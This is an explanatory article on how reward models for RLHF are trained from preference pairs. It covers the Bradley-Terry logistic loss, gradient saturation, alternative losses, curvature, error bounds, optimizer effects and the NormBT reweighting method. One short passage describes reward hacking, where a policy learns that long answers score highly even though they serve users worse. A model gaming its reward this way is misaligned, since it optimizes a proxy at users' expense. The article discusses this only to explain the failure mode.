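# How loss saturation decides which comparisons drive reward model training

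## How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number that scores how good the response is. Developers use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgments when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model, now called the policy, write new responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces human judges in this last step because the policy produces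 far more text than people could read.

Annotators usually find it easier to compare two responses than to score each one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but can often pick the more accurate or the safer of two. Reward models are therefore trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In one prompt from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One response tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and a rest. If an annotator prefers the second response, it is labelled chosen and the first is labelled rejected. The pair doesn't record how much better the chosen response was, or why.

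Datasets contain many thousands of such pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a quicker way to collect comparisons, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the developers used every pair the ranking implied, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the developers shuffled them separately into the dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, meaning it fitted the training pairs too closely to do well on new ones. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one batch solved the problem.

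### From text to a score

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token its last layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which encodes what the model has read so far. An ordinary language model has one more layer that turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers take that layer off and attach a linear head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

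$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h$ the hidden state at the last token, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. The last token is the natural place to read from because a model that works from left to right has processed the whole prompt and response by then. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model they had already trained to summarize, and gave the head random initial weights. Training then adjusts the head and usually the rest of the network, and $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers.

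### From comparisons to a loss

Training needs a loss, a formula that is large when the scores fit the labels badly and small when they fit well. The usual one comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A score can be negative and a strength cannot, so Lambert writes the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

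$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Write $\Delta$ for the score gap, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The model then gives the observed label a probability of $\sigma(\Delta)$.

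Maximum likelihood means choosing $\theta$ so that the labels in the dataset are as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of $\sigma(\Delta)$ over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each pair then contributes

$$L(\Delta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

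which is the logistic loss. The logarithm matters. As Lambert notes, maximizing the average probability of the labels is a different objective from maximizing their average log-probability, and it leads to a loss that treats badly misranked pairs quite differently.

This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding a constant $c$ to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, because $(r_i + c) - (r_j + c) = r_i - r_j$. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The $b$ in the linear head therefore cancels, so the comparisons provide no information about it. A score of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Developers who want a fixed zero have to set one afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

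Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the implied probabilities. If every score doubles, each pair keeps its ranking, but a gap of 0.8 becomes 1.6, and the implied probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred rises from 69% to 83%.

The derivation also assumes that one number per response can account for all the comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this is possible exactly when the log-odds of the preferences sum to zero around every cycle of responses. Suppose people pick A over B 73% of the time, and B over C also 73% of the time. Each figure corresponds to log-odds of 1, so the log-odds of A over C must be 2, which means people must pick A over C 88% of the time. Real preferences may not meet this condition, but developers fit the model anyway. Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the scores measure quality, because the same paper finds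 that a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers can satisfy the condition exactly.

### How hard one pair pulls

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the software computes the gradient of the loss, which is the list of its slopes with respect to every number in $\theta$, and moves $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction. For one pair the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors. The slope of $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $-e^{-\Delta}/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which equals $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, and so

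$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\sigma(-\Delta)\;\nabla_\theta \Delta$$

The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is the gradient weight, a single number that depends only on the loss and the current score gap. The factor $\nabla_\theta \Delta$ is the direction in which $\theta$ has to move to widen the gap. It depends on the network and the two texts, not on the loss applied to the gap. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses this split to show that $\nabla_\theta \Delta$ also differs in length from pair to pair, so the gradient weight determines only part of a pair's influence.

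For the logistic loss, the gradient weight is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking of the pair. At a gap of 0, the model scores both responses equally and the weight is 0.5. As the gap grows, the weight falls, to 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. This fall towards zero is called saturation. For a misranked pair, whose gap is negative, the weight rises towards 1 and levels off there. The logistic weight never quite reaches zero, whereas the weight for some other losses is exactly zero beyond a fixed gap, and others do not saturate at all.

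As a toy example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and the head has weights $w = (1, -0.5)$ and bias $b = 0.3$.

- The chosen response has hidden state $(1.0, 0.2)$ and scores $1.0 - 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2$.
- The rejected response has hidden state $(0.4, 0.6)$ and scores $0.4 - 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.4$.
- The gap is 0.8, the implied probability 0.69, the loss 0.37 and the gradient weight 0.31.

If training changes only the head, the update direction is the difference between the two hidden states, $(0.6, -0.4)$. One step of size 1 adds 0.31 times that difference to $w$, which becomes about $(1.19, -0.62)$. The gap grows to 0.96 and the gradient weight drops to 0.28, so the same pair will change $w$ slightly less on the next step. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the initial gap would have been −0.8 and the weight 0.69, more than twice 0.31.

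Suppose this pair is in a batch with two others, a misranked pair with a gap of −2 and an easy pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 5. The misranked pair has a weight of 0.88, the example pair 0.31 and the easy pair 0.007. A pair's gradient share is its weight divided by the total for the batch, so the shares are about 74%, 26% and less than 1%, respectively. All three pairs count equally in the average loss, but the easy pair has almost no effect on what the model learns next.

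### What can go wrong with the labels and the scores

Label noise means pairs whose chosen and rejected labels are swapped. It is hard to measure because developers report rates of agreement. In Stiennon et al., annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The InstructGPT annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things, and Zhao warns against treating all disagreement as noise. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts that some labels will favour the weaker response, including 31% of labels at a true gap of 0.8. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) makes this randomness adjustable by dividing the gap by a noise scale before applying the sigmoid.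 A larger scale makes the labels depend less on the difference in quality.

Calibration is how closely the preference probabilities a model implies match how often people actually prefer a response. Among a thousand pairs that a calibrated model scores 0.8 apart, people should prefer the higher-scoring response in about 690. A model can rank every pair correctly and still be badly calibrated, because stretching all the scores changes the probabilities but not the rankings.

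The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects which response is chosen. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, rescaled their reward models after the experiments to improve calibration and noted that this did not affect best-of-N results.

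Both best-of-N and reinforcement learning can optimize an imperfect score too far. In overoptimization, a policy's score on the learned reward keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. Measuring true quality with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for human preference. Their gold model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), labelled the pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. As they optimized against a small model, the gold score rose at first and later declined. Aouad and colleagues have since used the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

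Many authors use "reward hacking" as another name for overoptimization. The term is more useful for the behaviour behind it, in which a policy finds responses that score highly but fail the intended goal. In Zhao's example, annotators often prefer detailed answers because short ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model may then learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality, which leads the policy to write long answers that serve the user worse.

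### Direct preference optimization

Much of the experimental evidence on loss functions comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO, introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaces the score from the linear head with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it was before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. In theory the score also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, but this term cancels in the gap, as a constant does. The loss is again $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, with the same gradient weight at a given gap, so the same alternatives to the logistic loss apply.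 The gradient's direction is different, because each pair now moves the probabilities of particular tokens. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of model from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. In a small controlled test, both ranked the original responses perfectly, but on paraphrases the DPO-style score was right only about 2% of the time, while the linear head was still right every time. When the subject changed, for instance from general chat to mathematics or code, the DPO-style score did as well or better. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found the DPO-style score consistently worse than an explicit reward model in tests on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. DPO experiments are therefore good evidence about how a loss distributes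 gradient weight over pairs, but weaker evidence about how accurate a reward model trained with that loss would be.

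## How hard each loss pulls on each pair

Developers would most like to minimize the number of misranked pairs, which amounts to a loss of 1 for a misranked pair and 0 for a correctly ranked one. That loss is flat except for a step at a gap of zero, so its gradient weight is zero for almost every pair and gradient descent gets no signal for how to reduce it. The logistic loss and its many alternatives replace the step with a slope, and they differ in where the slope is steep.

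*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) collects several such losses from the older literature on classification. It requires each loss to be falling at a gap of zero, so that training pushes a tied pair in the right direction. All eight losses below meet this condition. The paper applies its losses to a policy, as DPO does, rather than to a reward model, but the formulas and weights are the same.

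### Eight losses and their weights

In the table, $p$ stands for $\sigma(\Delta)$ and $\gamma$ is a constant that developers choose.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient weight | Weight at large negative gaps | Saturates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ | $\sigma(-\Delta)$ | levels off at 1 | well-ranked pairs |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,m-\Delta)$ | 1 if $\Delta<m$, otherwise 0 | stays at 1 | well-ranked pairs |
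| Linear | $-\Delta$ | 1 | stays at 1 | neither |
| Exponential | $e^{-\Delta}$ | $e^{-\Delta}$ | grows exponentially | well-ranked pairs |
| Squared | $(\Delta-1)^2$ | $2(1-\Delta)$ | grows in proportion to the gap | neither |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(-\Delta)$ | $\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ | falls towards 0 | both |
| Ramp | $\min(1,\max(0,\frac{1-\Delta}{2}))$ | ½ if $-1<\Delta<1$, otherwise 0 | exactly 0 | both |
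| Focal | $-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$ | $(1-p)^\gamma\,[(1-p)-\gamma p\log p]$ | levels off at 1 | well-ranked pairs |

The sigmoid loss equals $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, so minimizing it maximizes the average probability of the labels. Lambert distinguishes this objective from maximum likelihood. Because the sigmoid loss lacks the logarithm used in maximum likelihood, it gives a badly misranked pair almost no weight, rather than a weight near 1.

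Whether a loss can saturate on misranked pairs depends on convexity. A loss is convex if its graph never bends downwards, which means that its gradient weight never rises as the gap grows. A convex loss that is falling at zero must therefore push every misranked pair at least as hard as it pushes a tie. The sigmoid, ramp and Savage losses can push misranked pairs less hard than ties because they aren't convex. The Savage loss, $\sigma(-\Delta)^2$, stays between 0 and 1 at all gaps, which a convex loss can't do unless it is constant, although Tang and colleagues list it as convex.

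The sigmoid, ramp and linear losses are also symmetric. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a loss as symmetric if $L(\Delta)+L(-\Delta)$ is the same for every gap $\Delta$. Differentiating that condition shows that the gradient weight is the same at $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$. Swapping the labels on a pair therefore reverses the gradient's direction without changing its size, which is part of why these losses interest people who work with noisy labels.

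The focal loss comes from image classification, where many easy examples can outweigh a few hard ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tried it on reward models, along with hinge and squared losses, and none of them beat the logistic loss on average. The focal loss multiplies the logistic loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$. Because this factor also changes with the gap, the gradient weight is the logistic weight times the factor, plus a second term from the product rule. With $\gamma=2$, a tied pair has a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.125 without the second term. That term also raises the weight above 1 for some misranked pairs, to a peak of about 1.13 at a gap near −2.8, so the focal loss isn't quite convex. On well-ranked pairs, the weight falls much faster than the logistic weight, and at a gap of 2 it is 0.005, about a twenty-fourth of the logistic weight.

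### One batch under each loss

Suppose a batch has five pairs, with score gaps of −4, −1, 0, 2 and 6. Under the logistic loss, their weights are 0.982, 0.731, 0.500, 0.119 and 0.002, which add up to 2.335. Dividing each weight by this total gives the pair's share of the gradient, shown in the top row of the next table. The other rows are calculated the same way, with $m=1$ for the hinge loss and $\gamma=2$ for the focal loss.

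| Loss | Δ = −4 | Δ = −1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 6 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 42% | 31% | 21% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| Hinge | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| Linear | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5 |
| Exponential | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% | 0% | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 3% | 34% | 44% | 18% | 0.4% | 0.57 |
| Ramp | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Focal | 50% | 36% | 14% | 0.2% | 0% | 2.2 |

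In the ramp row, the pair at −1 sits exactly on a corner of the ramp, where the slope jumps. The table uses the slope on the flat side. If it used the slope on the steep side, that pair and the tied pair would have 50% each.

The two misranked pairs together have 73% of the gradient under the logistic loss, 86% under the focal loss and 98% under the exponential loss. Under the linear loss they have 40%, because all five pairs have equal shares. Under the hinge loss, the pair at −4 has the same gradient as the tied pair. Under the sigmoid loss, the tied pair has the largest share, and the worst-ranked pair has a smaller share than the correctly ranked pair at 2.

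A pair's share of the batch can be small because its own weight is small or because another pair's weight is large. At a gap of 6, the exponential and logistic weights are both about 0.0025, but the pair's share is far smaller under the exponential loss because the pair at −4 has a weight of 55 there, compared with 0.98 under the logistic loss. Removing the pair at −4 would raise the tie's share from 2% to 26% under the exponential loss, and from 21% to 37% under the logistic loss. Under the exponential loss, one extreme pair can therefore determine how much the rest of the batch contributes, and if that pair's label is wrong, most of the step goes towards learning the error.

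The squared loss is missing from the table because its weights can be negative. For the five pairs they are 10, 4, 2, −2 and −10. The last two pairs are ranked correctly, but their gaps exceed the target of 1, so training pushes them down. It pushes the gap of 6 down as hard as it pushes the gap of −4 up. Shrinking the gap of a correctly ranked pair makes more sense when labels vary. If a fraction $q$ of people prefer one response, the average squared loss for that comparison is $q(\Delta-1)^2+(1-q)(\Delta+1)^2$, which is smallest at $\Delta=2q-1$. The best gap is therefore always between −1 and 1, and a gap of 6 is too large whatever people prefer. When the labels are perfectly consistent, the logistic loss instead keeps pushing the gaps towards infinity, as Tang and colleagues note.

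### Misranked pairs and near-ties

The logistic loss weights each pair by $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which equals $\sigma(-\Delta)$, so the most badly misranked pairs have the largest weights. In the batch above, the pair at −4 has almost twice the weight of the tie. Rafailov and colleagues describe this factor correctly for DPO, where each pair counts according to how wrongly the implicit reward orders it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the correct factor but then incorrectly states that gradients are largest for pairs whose two responses have similar scores. That is true if every pair in the batch is ranked correctly, because a tie is then the hardest case left.

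What peaks at a tie is the curvature of the loss, which is its second derivative. For the logistic loss this is

$$L''(\Delta)=\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)=p(1-p)$$

The weight measures how hard the loss pushes on a pair, and the curvature measures how quickly that push changes as the gap changes. The curvature is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at gaps of 2 and −2, and 0.018 at gaps of 4 and −4. Moving the gap of a badly misranked pair from −4 to −3 lowers its weight only from 0.98 to 0.95, while moving a gap from 0 to 1 lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.27.

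The curvature of the logistic loss has the same formula as the gradient weight of the sigmoid loss, so the sigmoid row of the batch table also shows how the five pairs divide the logistic loss's total curvature. Under the logistic loss, the pair at −4 has 42% of the gradient but only 3% of the curvature, while the tied pair has 21% of the gradient and 44% of the curvature.

Unlike the weight, the curvature doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose, and this makes it useful before anyone has labelled the pair. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use it to decide which pairs are worth sending to annotators. Their starting point is Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a set of observations determines the parameters of a model. If training changes only the linear head, and $x_i$ is the difference between the two hidden states in pair $i$, the information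 from the whole dataset is the matrix

$$\mathcal{I}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}$$

An uninformative pair has been compared to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. Everyone knows the result beforehand, so the match reveals little about either player's strength.

A near-tie isn't always the best pair to label, because the two responses may be almost identical, which makes $x_i$ close to zero too. With only one weight in the head, the information from a pair is proportional to $\Delta^2 p(1-p)$, which is zero at an exact tie and largest at a gap of about 2.4 in either direction. This fits Shen and colleagues' advice to compare responses with moderate differences in reward. They tested eight ways of selecting pairs, on two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The two most reliable methods maximize the determinant of the information matrix,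 which depends on both $p_i(1-p_i)$ and the differences in hidden states. Entropy sampling, one of the other methods, selects pairs only by how close their predicted probabilities are to 50%.

The common statement about near-ties is partly true if we average over the labels that annotators might give. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate, and it scores two responses 4 apart. Annotators will agree with the model 98.2% of the time, giving the pair a weight of 0.018, and disagree 1.8% of the time, giving it a weight of 0.982. The average weight is about 0.035, whereas a tied pair has a weight of 0.5 whichever response the annotator picks. In general, the average is $2p(1-p)$, twice the curvature. So near-ties have the largest expected weight before labelling if the model is well calibrated. After labelling, the pairs that the model badly misranks have the largest weights.

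### What large gaps do to an error bound

Curvature also controls how accurately a reward model can recover the true scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound on the error for a simplified reward model. The features are fixed, the true reward is a linear function of them, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights can vary, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

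$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert_{\Sigma}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the maximum likelihood estimate of the weights, $\theta^{*}$ the true weights, $d$ the number of features, $n$ the number of pairs and $C$ a constant. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that an error counts for more if it affects the gaps between the responses in the dataset. In this formula, $\gamma$ is the smallest curvature the logistic loss can have within the range of allowed gaps, and is unrelated to the $\gamma$ in the focal loss.

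To get this number, Zhu and colleagues cap the length of the feature vectors at $L$ and the length of the weight vector at $B$. No score can then exceed $LB$ in size, and no gap can exceed $2LB$. The curvature is smallest at the largest gap, so

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-2LB}+e^{2LB}}$$

(The main text of the paper prints $LB$ in the exponents for this case, but the proof in the appendix arrives at $2LB$.)

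The error bound gets worse very quickly as the largest possible gap increases. If gaps can reach 2, $\gamma$ is 0.105, but if they can reach 6, it is 0.0025. Because the bound is proportional to $1/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$, keeping the same guarantee would take about 1,800 times as many pairs. The bound worsens because labels become almost certain at large gaps. Out of 100 labels, the weaker response should win about twice at a gap of 4 and usually not at all at a gap of 6. Such labels make it clear which response is better but contain very little information about how much better it is.

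This is a worst-case guarantee, so a real dataset with some large gaps doesn't necessarily need thousands of times more labels. The bound treats every pair as if it had the minimum curvature, even if most of the gaps are small. The Fisher information that Shen and colleagues use is less pessimistic because it weights each pair by its own curvature. Real reward models also train the features along with the head. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but this adds a term that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

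Clear-cut comparisons are still useful despite their low curvature. If the true gap is large but the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, the logistic weight is high and the pair strongly corrects the ordering. The pair stops contributing much only after the model has learned to rank it correctly, when its labels barely constrain the size of the gap.

### Why shares matter more than absolute weights

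The total weights in the batch table range from 0.5 to 58, but these totals matter less than they seem to, because doubling a loss doubles all its weights without changing their proportions. Whether the doubling affects training depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns a gradient into a change in $\theta$. In plain stochastic gradient descent, the change is the gradient times a constant called the learning rate, so doubling the loss doubles the change. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) contrasts this with Adam, describing the size of Adam's updates as dependent only on the learning rate, not on the size of the gradients.

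Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, achieve this by keeping two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient ($m$) and one of its squared gradient ($v$). The step is

$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient is $c$ times larger, then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both $c$ times larger, and $c$ cancels apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$.

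In the five-pair batch, the total weight under the exponential loss is about 100 times the total under the sigmoid loss. If all the pairs pulled $\theta$ in the same direction and with the same strength per unit of weight, stochastic gradient descent would take a step 100 times longer at the same learning rate. Adam rescales the gradient, so its steps would be about equally long under both losses. But this doesn't even out the differences between pairs, because the software adds their gradients together before Adam rescales the sum. A pair that supplies 93% of the sum still supplies 93% afterwards. Gradient shares are therefore a better guide than total weight to how two losses will differ in practice. Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained their reward models with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so multiplying one of their losses by a constant would have made little difference to the result.

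The cancellation is exact only if the scaling factor stays the same throughout training and $\varepsilon$ is zero, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) explains. Saturation breaks the first condition, because the weights shrink as the model improves. Adam does adjust to smaller gradients, but with Kingma and Ba's default settings, its average of squared gradients mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps. An entire reward model training run can be about that short. Liu and colleagues went through about 82,000 pairs twice in batches of 128, or about 1,280 steps. If the gradient kept its direction but suddenly became ten times smaller halfway through a run of this length, Adam's steps would still be only about a sixth of their original size by the end. Absolute weights therefore still somewhat affect how fast a model learns late in a short run.

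The shares can also affect the length of the steps. When gradients point in different directions from one batch to the next, they partly cancel in $m$ but not in $v$, so Adam takes shorter steps. Gradients will probably vary more in direction under a loss that concentrates them on one or two pairs per batch than under one that spreads them out, because a few pairs are less representative of the dataset than many.

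### Origins in learning to rank

Most of these losses are older than reward models. Search engines have to rank documents for a query, and from the late 1990s researchers trained them on pairs in which one document was more relevant than the other. Reward modeling is the same problem, with a prompt in place of the query and responses in place of documents. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* gives the pairwise methods a common form, a loss applied to the difference between two documents' scores, and the methods differ in which loss they use.

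The ranking support vector machine, which Herbrich and colleagues developed around 1999, uses the hinge loss with a required margin of 1. It adapts the support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Examples beyond the margin don't affect the solution, just as pairs beyond $m$ have no gradient weight in a reward model trained with the hinge loss. The loss is still common in search, and Roitman describes training rerankers with it.

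The exponential loss comes from boosting, which builds an accurate classifier by adding up many weak ones. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, dates from 1995. It gives each training example a weight that decays exponentially with how well the current classifier handles it, then normalizes the weights to sum to one. RankBoost (Freund et al., 2003) does the same for pairs, and its normalized weights are exactly the gradient shares of the exponential loss.

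RankNet introduced the logistic loss to the field. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) scored documents with a neural network, turned the difference between two scores into a probability with a sigmoid, and trained the network by gradient descent. They tested it on artificial data and on data from a commercial search engine. Developers train reward models the same way today, apart from the inputs and the size of the network.

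*Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) criticizes earlier pairwise models for treating all pairs as equally important, an objection that applies to all three methods. The criticism is about how much each pair counts in the total loss, since RankNet's gradient weights already differ from pair to pair. But those weights depend only on the score gap, and in a search engine a mistake at the top of the results should count more than the same mistake on the fifth page. LambdaRank, a successor to RankNet described in detail in Burges's *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (2010), addresses this by changing the gradient directly, multiplying each pair's RankNet weight by the amount that swapping the two documents would change the quality of the ranking. An ensemble of LambdaMART models, a version built from boosted trees, won the main track of Yahoo's 2010 ranking competition.

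## Why pairs with equal score gaps can move the model unequally

A pair's gradient is its gradient weight times $\nabla_\theta\Delta$, whose length also varies from pair to pair. Two pairs with the same score gap have the same weight under any loss, but they can still move the model by very different amounts. Gradient shares don't reflect this difference because they depend only on the weights.

### The exact result for the head

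The score gap is $w\cdot(h_c-h_r)$, where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, so its gradient with respect to $w$ is $h_c-h_r$. For the logistic loss, the length of the head's gradient is therefore

$$\lVert\nabla_w L\rVert=\sigma(-\Delta)\,\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert$$

The second factor is the representation distance, the straight-line distance between the two hidden states. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. Xie and colleagues also derive it. Any other loss has its own gradient weight in place of $\sigma(-\Delta)$.

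The earlier toy pair's hidden states differed by $(0.6,-0.4)$, a distance of 0.72. Suppose another pair's hidden states differ by $(1.8,2.0)$. The head $w=(1,-0.5)$ gives this pair a score gap of $1.8-1.0=0.8$, the same as the first pair, so both have a weight of 0.31. But the second pair's distance is 2.69, which makes its gradient 3.7 times as long.

The effect on the gap is larger still. Razin and colleagues work out how one training step on a pair changes the score of any response when only the head is trainable. The change is the learning rate $\eta$, times the pair's weight, times the dot product of that response's hidden state with $h_c-h_r$. Applying this to the pair's own two responses and subtracting gives

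$$\text{change in }\Delta=\eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert^2$$

With a learning rate of 1, the first toy pair's gap grows from 0.8 to 0.96, while the second pair's gap grows to about 3.0. The second increase is 14 times the first, even though both pairs started with the same gap and the same weight.

Distance also limits how large a gap can be, because a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Hong and colleagues trained four reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and found that the length of $w$ stayed close to 1. With a head of length 1, a pair at a distance of 0.5 must have a gap between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives it a logistic weight between 0.38 and 0.62. Whether the model ranks such a pair correctly has little effect on its weight, and the short distance shrinks its gradient either way. In the badly misranked pairs that dominate a batch under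 the logistic loss, the two responses must therefore be far apart.

### A ceiling for the rest of the network

The head has a few thousand parameters out of billions. For the others, call them $\phi$, let $J_c$ and $J_r$ be the Jacobians, the matrices that record how each hidden state changes as $\phi$ changes. The gradient of the gap with respect to $\phi$ is $(J_c-J_r)^\top w$. Xie and colleagues assume that some constant $K$ satisfies $\lVert J_c-J_r\rVert\le K\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert$. In words, if two responses have similar hidden states, a change in the network must affect those states similarly. Combining the head and the rest by Pythagoras then gives

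$$\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert\;\le\;\sigma(-\Delta)\,\sqrt{1+K^2\lVert w\rVert^2}\;\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert$$

This upper bound doesn't prove that gradients grow in proportion to distance. The head's own gradient gives a lower bound of $\sigma(-\Delta)\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert$, so the length of the full gradient lies between the two. If the square root is 100, one pair could be twice as far apart as another with the same weight and still have a gradient 50 times shorter. The assumption could also fail, since two different texts can have nearly the same hidden state and still react differently to a change in $\phi$. Xie and colleagues cite the upper bound as grounds for treating the length of $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ as proportional to distance, but their case depends on measurements.

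Measurements mostly support the link between representation distance and the length of $\nabla_\theta\Delta$. The correlation between the two was 0.93 in gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, it was 0.68 at the start of reward model training and 0.93 after some training. A correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so distance is only a rough guide to gradient length early in the Llama model's training. Xie and colleagues also sorted pairs into bins with nearly equal score gaps and found that, within each bin, pairs with more distant representations had systematically longer gradients.

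They then compared the four categories of RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is known to be better. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the shortest gradients on average. Safety pairs had much larger distances, which makes sense if one response refuses a harmful request and the other fulfils it. The responses in a reasoning pair may differ by a single letter. In one such pair, both contain a Go function that should return the largest prime factor of a non-prime number $n$. The correct function tests whether each divisor $j$ is prime, but the other tests $n$ itself, so it always returns 1. The reward model trained with the ordinary logistic loss preferred the wrong response.

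### Dividing the distance out

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's logistic loss by

$$\tilde w=\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert+\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distance and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. After each batch, $\mu$ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. A pair at half the average distance counts double, and a pair at twice the average counts half. Training treats $\tilde w$ as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by manipulating the distance. Dividing by the length of $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ would equalize the full gradients, but that requires extra computation for every pair, whereas the hidden states are already available.

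With NormBT, pairs with equal gradient weights have equally long gradients in the head. Their score gaps still change by different amounts, because NormBT cancels only one of the two factors of distance in the formula for the change in $\Delta$. In the toy example, the far pair's gap would grow 3.7 times as much as the near pair's, down from 14 times without NormBT.

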